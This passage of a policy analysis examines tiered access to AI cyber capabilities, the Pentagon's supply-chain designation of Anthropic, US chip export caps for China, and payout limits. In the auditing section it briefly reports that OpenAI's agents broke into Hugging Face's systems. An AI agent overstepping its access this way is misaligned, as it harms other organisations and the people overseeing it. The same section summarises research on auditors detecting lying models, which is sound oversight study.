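An organization's own red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. This helps distinguish testers from criminals, who ask similar questions, but Anthropic still has to trust that the confirmation is true.

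In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference, and it keeps its biology safeguards in place.

By default, members may work only on their own organization's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, who may then receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a member's customers prompt the model directly. This rule against resale helps Anthropic keep track of who is using the model.

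Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic's staff review automated safety alerts. Organizations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention can also use the program without it for internal work, so Anthropic can't review those prompts if it becomes suspicious later.

Some conditions are enforced automatically, so nobody has to accuse the customer of anything or decide whether it acted in bad faith. For example, if an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the organization is back within the limit.

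Anthropic can refuse an applicant because someone might divert the capabilities or a government might compel access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the Specialized tier. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without a new review for current models. In December, it made Mythos 5.2 available to qualifying public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

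### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI had a tiered system before Anthropic did. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program loosens restrictions for verified security professionals and lets companies request access for a whole team. Researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to a smaller, invitation-only program.

In September OpenAI said it would use its Daybreak cyber-defense program to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full capabilities.

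A developer that runs such a program gains power over the security industry, as the word "kingmakers" in Axios' headline suggests. A testing firm without access must compete for clients against firms that can check code many times faster. If the developer also sells security products, it may be deciding which of its competitors get the best tools.

### Making a restricted tier compulsory

These programs are voluntary, so a developer can end its program at any time. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to withhold certain capabilities from unverified customers. The rule would have to define those capabilities, probably through a test, and set out who qualifies for access, what the developer must monitor and how a refused applicant can appeal. The legal basis could be a new statute or a condition in an official license.

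A regulator could also hold developers to their promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its published safety framework. But when they scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, the companies scored between 8% and 34%, and many phrases were as weak as "may consider". A company that has promised only to consider a restricted tier doesn't break its promise by abandoning one. Regulators would therefore need to require specific commitments first.

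A duty to refuse unverified customers would stop developers from competing by dropping their checks. A separate duty to serve everyone who qualifies would help a small bank or rural hospital that a developer finds unprofitable, but it would also force the developer to supply customers it distrusts. An independent body could decide disputed cases, and Anthropic has suggested that such a body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. The developer should still be able to suspend a customer immediately, before any appeal is heard, because the customer could carry out an attack long before the appeal is decided.

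The EU's AI Act requires a developer to provide documentation to companies that build on its model, unless the exemption for open models applies. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. It covers the model's intended tasks, how to integrate the model, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the developer's acceptable-use policy and, where relevant, the training data. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

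A company building a recruitment tool on another company's model could learn where the model tends to fail before using it to rank applicants. The model's developer must pass on its acceptable-use policy, but this duty doesn't require it to ban particular uses or check whether the recruitment company complies. If the recruitment company retrains the model heavily, it may become legally responsible as a developer. The European Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold for the retraining at one third of the computation used to train the original model.

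### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful" uses

The US government's largest dispute over use conditions was about limits a developer wanted to place on the government's own use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

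Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A commander can't depend on a tool whose supplier might object halfway through an operation, and elected governments normally decide how to fight. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit on a new technology, because legislators may not yet have considered what it makes possible. A supplier can also ordinarily decline work it objects to, and the customer can buy elsewhere.

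Besides buying elsewhere, the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for its contracts. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used two statutes to do this on March 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Chatham House reported that Anthropic was the first US company to be designated a supply-chain risk.

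#### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and won one case. On August 27 a federal judge in California rejected the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. A permanent injunction blocks that designation. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

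On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the supplier doesn't need a malicious motive.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The judges concluded that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had caused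 the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they excused the department's failure to follow the required procedures beforehand because it was harmless.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act did require malice. The wording partly supports her, since "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and "maliciously" adding functions. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" instead of "adversary". But the majority's reading is very broad, because almost every software company can update its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply-chain risk.

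On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

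The FASCSA designation remains in force in the meantime. In September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defense contractors to treat the order as an active requirement, and a cautious company will probably stop using Claude for Pentagon work without waiting for written instructions.

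#### The government's wider terms

The administration has also tried to remove suppliers' limits on AI use across the government. Chatham House reported that a national security directive of June 5 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. The government also proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys for all lawful government purposes. These were still proposals in late June, and HSF Kramer expected they could take effect by early fall.

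OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon will accept some limits on how it uses AI. In July OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon agreed to restrictions much like those it had rejected from Anthropic. The difference may lie in the exact wording or in who decides whether a use is forbidden, and who decides matters more than which uses are listed.

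A week after the June directive, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreigner. The administration was rejecting a developer's conditions on the government's use of models while imposing much stricter conditions on everyone else's. These positions are consistent if one believes only the government should decide how people use powerful models. But they remove a check on the government, because a company can no longer refuse a lawful but dangerous use without risking its other defense business.

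### Whether anyone can enforce a promise about use

The main objection to use conditions is that a promise means little once the customer has the capability. This is mostly right for weights, because the developer can't watch what the recipient does with them. Its only remaining control is the refusals it trained into the model, which a determined recipient can usually undo.

In the Pentagon case, the majority treated this remaining control as part of the security risk. Any condition that a supplier can enforce by itself also gives it a way to fail the customer, so customers with the most at stake have the strongest reason to reject the most effective conditions.

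The objection is much weaker for hosted access, because the host can see the use and stop it. Revocation still can't take back what the customer has learned. According to unwire.hk, Booz Allen, a defense contractor in Glasswing, said one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems, with 138 collections of code, in 12 days. A dishonest member with the same access to code could learn a great deal about other people's systems in that time. Closing a one-year account on day 12 would prevent 97% of the planned days of use, but perhaps much less of the harm. How quickly the host notices misuse therefore matters at least as much as its power to revoke access.

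Remote compute falls in between, because a provider can end a rental but may not know that the customer is breaking a promise about how the chips would be used.

A promise that nobody can verify still has some value when the customer has assets and a reputation to lose. If an employee revealed that a bank had secretly passed weights to a partner, the bank could be sued and lose access to future models. The contract also lets the developer stop serving the bank without first proving a crime. These threats do little to deter a criminal who expects to disappear. They are also weak against a government, which can retaliate against its supplier, as one did against Anthropic when the company refused to drop its limits on use.

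## Caps on quantity and rules on who is served

Counting the chips a customer receives is much easier than finding out what the customer does with them, so limits on quantity appeal to regulators who doubt that anyone can enforce a promise about use. In January 2026 the United States adopted such a limit for China, allowing sales of some advanced chips up to half the amount that American customers had received.

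### Caps, trigger thresholds and priority rules

A cap limits the quantity a supplier may transfer, and supply stops when the supplier reaches it. A trigger threshold is a quantity above which a duty begins, and supply can continue if the supplier meets that duty. The 12 million TPP figure in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power is a trigger threshold because an operator can apply for a license to exceed it. A priority rule determines whose orders the supplier fills first, without setting a quantity.

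Suppose a company makes 100,000 chips in a year, American customers order 90,000 and Chinese customers order 30,000. If shipments to China are capped at half of US shipments, the company can fill the whole Chinese order and ship the other 70,000 chips to American customers, because the cap would be 35,000. That leaves the Americans 20,000 chips short. If American customers have priority instead, they get all 90,000 and the Chinese customers get 10,000.

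Now suppose the company makes 300,000 chips and Chinese customers order 200,000. They could buy all 200,000 under the priority rule but only 45,000 under the cap. A government that wants to limit a rival needs a cap, and one that wants to protect its own buyers from shortages needs a priority rule. A trigger threshold wouldn't settle either case, because an official would still have to decide whether to grant the license.

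### What a regulator can count

| Unit | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and shipments | A fast chip counts the same as a slow one |
| TPP | Sales, and the size of a data center | Ignores memory and the links between chips |
| Chip-hours | Rentals | Doesn't separate training from everyday use |
| Tokens | Hosted access | The same task can take ten times as many on another model |
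| Accounts | Hosted access for vetted users | One person can open several, and thousands can share one |
| Copies of weights | Private transfers to named recipients | The supplier has to trust the recipient's count |

Capping downloads of published weights would do little to limit their spread. If a developer allowed only 10,000 downloads, anyone else could get the file from one of the first 10,000 people. The number of downloads is also a poor measure of use, since one company can serve millions of people from a single copy.

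### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

On January 15, BIS published a rule on exporting chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China or Macau (Federal Register, 2026). BIS used to presume that it would deny a license for these exports. It now considers applications case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter provides a set of certificates.

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A chip running a language model has to read the weights repeatedly as it writes an answer, so slow memory leaves it waiting much of the time.

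| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 81 TPP below the limit, so BIS presumably chose the number to let it through.

The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS would review an application from Tencent for H200s case by case if the data center were in Shenzhen, but would presume denial if it were in Singapore. This is odd from a security standpoint, because American officials could inspect a building in Singapore far more easily.

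#### The 50% ceiling

The exporter must show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of the total shipped to American customers for use at home. Both totals are for the same product, so its TPP cancels out and the exporter can count chips:

*E* ≤ 0.5 × *U*

Here *E* is the number of chips exported to China and Macau, and *U* is the number shipped to US users since the product first went on sale. If US users have received 400,000 chips, the export cap is 200,000. The table shows what could happen a year later if the exporter has already sent all 200,000.

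| US sales during the next year | *U* | Ceiling | Room for further exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 700,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| 40,000 | 440,000 | 220,000 | 20,000 |
| None | 400,000 | 200,000 | None |

Falling US sales slow the growth of the ceiling but can't lower it, because *U* includes every chip shipped since launch. Once American customers move on to a newer chip, the ceiling on the old one stops rising, but an exporter can still export whatever remains of its allowance.

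BIS also has to track other pending licenses. With a ceiling of 200,000 chips, four applications for 80,000 each would comply if BIS checked them separately, but together they would exceed the ceiling by 120,000.

BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The ceiling serves that goal only product by product. It doesn't count chips that China makes or smuggles in, and it rises with American demand regardless of what China's military could do with the extra chips.

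#### The certificates

The rule also gives American buyers broad priority. An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any existing or new US order, allowing for normal lead times. This covers orders for any of its advanced chips, not just the model it wants to export. The exporter must also certify that it won't divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check delivery dates, but it's much harder to know what a factory in Taiwan would have made without the Chinese orders.

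Before export, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample it selects rather than every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. Testing can show that a chip is faster than the exporter claimed, but not where the chip will go after it reaches China.

To deal with that risk, the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer checks. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Military and intelligence users may not have remote access. A Chinese cloud company could leave a name off the list, and BIS would have little chance of discovering the omission from Washington.

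### How many chips followed

In November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export statute to publish the license records, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, or 26%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals came from 21 applications, according to an automated news report, J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

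Exporting all 879,000 chips within the ceiling would have required that American users had received at least 1,758,000 of the same products. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. The certificates exclude military users, so BIS must have judged that being on the list doesn't by itself make a company a military user.

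Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. Buyers had received none by May, and in July the head of BIS said that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. China was restricting imports through its own licenses. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each Chinese company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The records show a higher number for Tencent.

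By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending October 25, then said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000. Either NVIDIA had not booked most of the 600,000 as sales by the end of that quarter, or the reported number is too high.

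These figures are weak evidence of how well the American ceiling works, because Beijing's restrictions and NVIDIA's decision probably stopped shipments before the ceiling could. They are more useful for judging the main argument for selling. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. But Beijing is restricting imports to help those competitors, so American permission has a limited effect on whether Chinese companies keep buying from NVIDIA.

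### Quotas for countries and companies

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 relied on caps much more heavily. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the largest chip clusters to be in countries with a comparatively low risk of diversion. It had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

The rule put no national quota on 18 allied destinations and kept the arms-embargoed countries almost entirely shut out. Most other countries would have been subject to several limits between 2025 and 2027:

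| Who or what | Limit | Rough number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A small buyer, per year | 26.9 million TPP without a license | 1,700 |
| A whole country | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| A company with approved security, per country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

Small orders and purchases by approved companies didn't count toward a country's quota. A government could double its quota by agreeing to match American security and export rules. Approved American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

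The national quota was the same for India as for Malta, which has a population roughly 2,500 times smaller. It also divided the European Union, because Germany had no quota but Poland and Portugal did. The exemption for small orders was better designed. It would have let a university buy more than a thousand chips without competing for the national quota, which is too few to pose much risk of frontier training.

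BIS never enforced these quotas, so nobody knows whether they would have kept chips out of China or merely sent buyers to other suppliers.

In March 2026, news organizations reported that the Commerce Department was drafting a replacement with tiers based on order size. Small installations would have gone through a simpler process, while those of around 200,000 chips or more might have required security guarantees from the buyer's government or investment in American AI. The department withdrew the draft that same month. The tiers would have set conditions for approval without capping the size of an order. They would have favored countries with money to invest, which are not necessarily the countries that guard their chips well.

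### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, from Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have required manufacturers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China. Congress dropped it from the annual defense bill in 2025 after NVIDIA led a lobbying campaign with White House support, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The January rule then made a similar priority a condition of a license, but BIS can remove that condition without asking Congress.

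This kind of priority does not harm American buyers, and it is hard to argue that Chinese companies should be served before them. The objections are mostly practical. The manufacturer has to keep offering chips at home and wait for answers before it can promise a delivery date abroad. The benefit is also small if American customers no longer want the older chip.

Banks now backs the AI Overwatch Act, which would go much further by blocking sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4 to include the act in the 2026 defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

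The priority could survive in a weaker form, as in an earlier version proposed in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would have required the head of BIS to certify, before approving a license, that the sale wouldn't reduce the supply of such chips to Americans. Congress would then have had 30 days to block the sale. American buyers would not have had a right of first refusal. The amendment would also have canceled every existing license for these chips in China.

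Mast's text would also let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. They would have to pass annual audits and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, much as the Diffusion Rule required of approved American cloud companies. A large cloud company could easily meet those conditions, but a startup whose only data center is in Norway, where electricity is cheap, would fail the requirement to keep half its computing power in the United States.

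### Could a cap work for hosted models?

A cap on chips makes some sense because computing power adds up. A laboratory with 200,000 chips can train models that one with 2,000 can't. The harm from a hosted model depends more on what people use it for than on how much they use it, since one answer about a pathogen could do more damage than a billion about spreadsheets.

A national limit on tokens would also be hard to administer. If advertising agencies and other companies in Portugal used up the country's allowance by November, a hospital in Porto could lose access. Officials would have to divide the allowance among customers and revise it whenever a new model used more tokens for the same work. Customers who wanted more could also get around the limit by connecting through another country, such as Spain.

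Distillation is the best case for a cap because copying a model this way takes a large number of answers. But the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude spread 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts. To reduce the total by 90% without closing any accounts, Anthropic would have had to cap each one at about 67 exchanges, which an office worker could use up in a week. It would be more practical to require customers to explain what they are doing when their usage passes a high threshold, and to look for accounts that behave alike.

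Caps work better when the recipients are few and known. Anthropic limits the number of users in its most permissive security tiers, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group. Both groups are small enough for staff to vet and monitor. A regulator could cap access to a dangerous capability in the same way without limiting ordinary use of the model.

### Who goes without

RUSI describes three effects of treating the allocation of limited supply as a matter of national security: fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

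The paper uses "fragmentation" to mean that each developer invents its own tiers and each government makes its own demands. Some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have or how much they are allowed to test. An evaluator who wants to compare models from two companies may have to negotiate twice and still get results that aren't comparable.

Rules on who is served can exclude every country except the United States. RUSI expects excluded countries to build their own models or turn to open ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and a British group that includes BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But Singapore may have just wanted a cheap model that it could alter, and the British announcement doesn't show that the group can train a frontier model. The evidence that access restrictions caused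 these decisions is weak, though the restrictions probably made the decisions easier to defend.

RUSI is most concerned about capture. A developer that negotiates alone with a government has little power to refuse its demands. The developer may also not want to refuse, because being a trusted partner can bring contracts and keep competitors out. RUSI argues that a shared, published standard would help companies resist. That seems right for small demands, but a standard wouldn't have protected Anthropic from an order it had 90 minutes to obey.

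The case for rationing is still fairly strong when a capability is new, because defenders benefit from a head start and a developer can't properly vet thousands of applicants at once. RUSI accepts that vetting experts and controlling where they work are reasonable grounds for tiered access. The case is also fairly strong when the good is physically scarce, as advanced chips are. The seller has to ration the chips anyway, and without a rule they go to whoever pays most or has the best relationship with the manufacturer.

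Rationing is much harder to justify once the shortage or the head start has ended. RUSI recommends borrowing principles from computer security, such as giving users only the access they need and only for a limited time. If allocation followed the same principles, a restriction would expire unless someone justified renewing it. The trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409, which has no time limit, would then need one.

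### Duties to supply

A government can also set a minimum instead of a cap, by requiring a developer to serve certain parties. The strongest candidates for required access are defenders of critical infrastructure, government testers and auditors.

The obvious precedent for serving defenders first is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which American presidents have used to make companies accept certain orders and fill them before others. Lawmakers wrote it with goods such as steel in mind, and it doesn't fit hosted models well, because a water company may need a model with fewer safeguards as well as faster service. Executive Order 14409 only encourages officials to help rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools.

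Price may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. At the rates Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, a hospital that had the model read 200 million tokens of code and write 20 million would pay $7,500. Hiring someone to repair the code would probably cost far more. A duty to supply the model would therefore help a small hospital much less than a duty or grant that also covered technical staff.

Government testers have much stronger rights in Europe than in the United States, where early access is voluntary. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the Commission's AI Office because it is also their regulator. That reluctance is understandable, but if testers need permission, they will learn the least from companies that have serious problems to hide.

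Auditors are in the weakest position. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they could address only seven questions agreed beforehand, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. California's incident-reporting law didn't apply, because it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks outside of testing.

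A duty to admit auditors would have to specify what access and resources auditors get. Goyal and colleagues tested different terms by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying how far each could see inside a model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and computing power |
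| Detect a developer that reports false answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | Access to one internal layer; further layers added little |

When the auditors faced kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but more computing power did. Some of these resources can therefore replace others. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internal workings could let an auditor ask more questions instead. That might be a fair exchange for a study of discrimination, but a poor one if the auditor suspects the company is faking its answers.

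Two of the three experiments used classifiers far simpler than a frontier model, so the quantities won't carry over directly. The results are still a good reason to avoid a single standard such as the "appropriate access" in the EU's code of practice. A regulator could instead set minimums for each type of audit, including the number of queries, the depth of access and the computing power that the developer must provide.

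## How limits on payments to owners differ

Companies and their regulators also use "distribution" to mean a payment from a company to its owners. A payout limit caps or bans such payments, including dividends, profit shares and buybacks (in which a company pays shareholders for their shares). A headline about "distribution restrictions" on an AI developer could therefore mean that it must stop serving foreigners or paying its shareholders.

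### The Basel buffer for banks

The best-established payout limit applies to banks. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from major economies agree on standards, wants banks to hold capital above the minimum so they can absorb losses in a bad year.

The main measure is a bank's common equity ratio. Common equity is roughly the money that shareholders have put into the bank or left in it, and the ratio divides this by the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The minimum is 4.5%, and a "capital conservation buffer" adds another 2.5 percentage points. A bank can operate with less than the full buffer, but it must then keep part of its earnings, as the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets out:

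| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Share it may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | None |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% | 20% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% | 40% |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% | 60% |
| Above 7% | 0% | No limit |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, €5.5 billion in common equity and €1 billion in earnings. Its common equity ratio is 5.5%, so it may pay out a combined €200 million in dividends, buybacks and discretionary staff bonuses. To pay €300 million, it can raise the other €100 million from investors.

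The US version, in eCFR's *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, uses the same percentages but applies them every quarter. The Federal Reserve can approve a larger payment if it wouldn't endanger the bank. The rule also prevents past dividends from using up the whole allowance. If a bank earned $4 billion over the past four quarters and has already paid out $3.5 billion, the percentage applies to the quarterly average of $1 billion rather than the remaining $500 million.

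According to the Basel Committee, these constraints "only relate to distributions, not the operation of the bank". A bank that can't pay a dividend can still lend to the same borrowers. A distribution condition on AI instead restricts whom the developer serves and leaves it free to pay its owners.

### The order on defense contractors

Governments can also attach payout limits to public contracts. In January 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14372, published in the Federal Register as *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026). Its opening section declares an immediate ban on dividends and buybacks by underperforming large contractors until they improve.

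The rest of the order is more limited. It tells the Pentagon to identify contractors that have paid their owners while performing badly, investing too little, producing too slowly or neglecting government orders. The Pentagon notifies each contractor and negotiates for 15 days, during which the contractor may submit a repair plan approved by its board. If that fails, officials can use the Defense Production Act or the contract's remedies. The order also tells the Pentagon to include a ban on payouts during periods of underperformance in future contracts. That clause is probably the strongest part legally because a contractor agrees to it, while it is doubtful that a president can forbid a private company's dividend by declaration alone. Mondaq's *Defense Contractors Face Ban On Stock Buybacks And Dividends* points out that the order doesn't make clear whether it covers only contractors above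 a certain size.

A Senate committee approved a stricter version in June as Section 815 of the annual defense bill. From mid-2027, the Pentagon could sign a contract only if the contractor agreed not to pay dividends or buy back its own or its parent's listed shares. A contractor could get a waiver by committing to an approved plan for investing in defense production. Jamison (2026), in *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*, described the measure as targeting contractors that miss performance requirements. But according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*, it would cover every Pentagon contractor, regardless of size or whether it delivers on time. On that reading, Microsoft, which pays a regular dividend and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, would need a waiver.

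The House's bill has no such provision, and in November more than three dozen industry associations asked Congress to leave it out of the final version, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. The Aerospace Industries Association had argued in June that the provision would discourage investment and keep new companies out of the defense market. That worry is reasonable for a ban that applies regardless of performance, since investors are less willing to fund a company that may not be able to pay them.

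### OpenAI's profit cap

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors and voluntarily limited what they could earn. According to OpenAI (2019), first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later ones to get a lower multiple. Microsoft was not in the first round, Fortune (2019) reported, so the cap of 100 times the investment didn't necessarily apply to it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change.

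OpenAI's cap limited an investor's total return, while the Basel buffer limits each year's payments. The cap was a private agreement, so no public regulator applied it, and it never restricted who could use OpenAI's models.

OpenAI removed its cap on payments to owners when it restructured in October 2025. Sam Altman had written in May that the capped structure made sense when it looked as though there might be one dominant effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work), as quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. The company also needed to raise a lot of money, which is easier with ordinary shares. After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.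 The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the total value that the company eventually pays out and *T* the most that all the capped investors together could have received. Suppose that under the old structure the nonprofit got nothing until the investors had reached their caps, and everything afterwards. Ignoring the warrant and any later sale of new shares, the old structure was better for the nonprofit only if

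*V* − *T* > 0.26 × *V*, which means *V* > 1.35 × *T*

OpenAI's nonprofit does better with ordinary shares than under the earlier caps on investors' returns, unless the company's value exceeds the combined caps by more than about 35%. Outsiders don't know the total of those caps. Writing on behalf of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has access to major resources before AGI arrives. That is a real advantage, but the caps mattered most if one company became extraordinarily rich, and the public interest now has a much smaller claim in that case.

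### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes a different way of sharing such wealth, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Its subtitle, *Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good*, uses "distributing" in yet another sense, to mean sharing something out among the public.

The size of the gift depends on the company's profit as a share of world economic output. In the paper's illustrative scheme, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. If world output is $100 trillion, a company earning $150 billion would owe $500 million. One earning $2 trillion would owe $9 billion on its profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, plus $200 billion on its profit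 above $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion.

The clause is more like a tax that the company imposes on itself than a payout limit, because the company can pay its owners everything that remains after it meets the obligation. Promising a share of profits that may never come costs a company little when it signs, which helps in getting companies to agree. But a company will have the strongest reason to escape the clause when it owes the most, and by then it will be able to afford a strong legal challenge.

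### Money compared with capability

| | Payout limit | Distribution condition |
|---|---|---|
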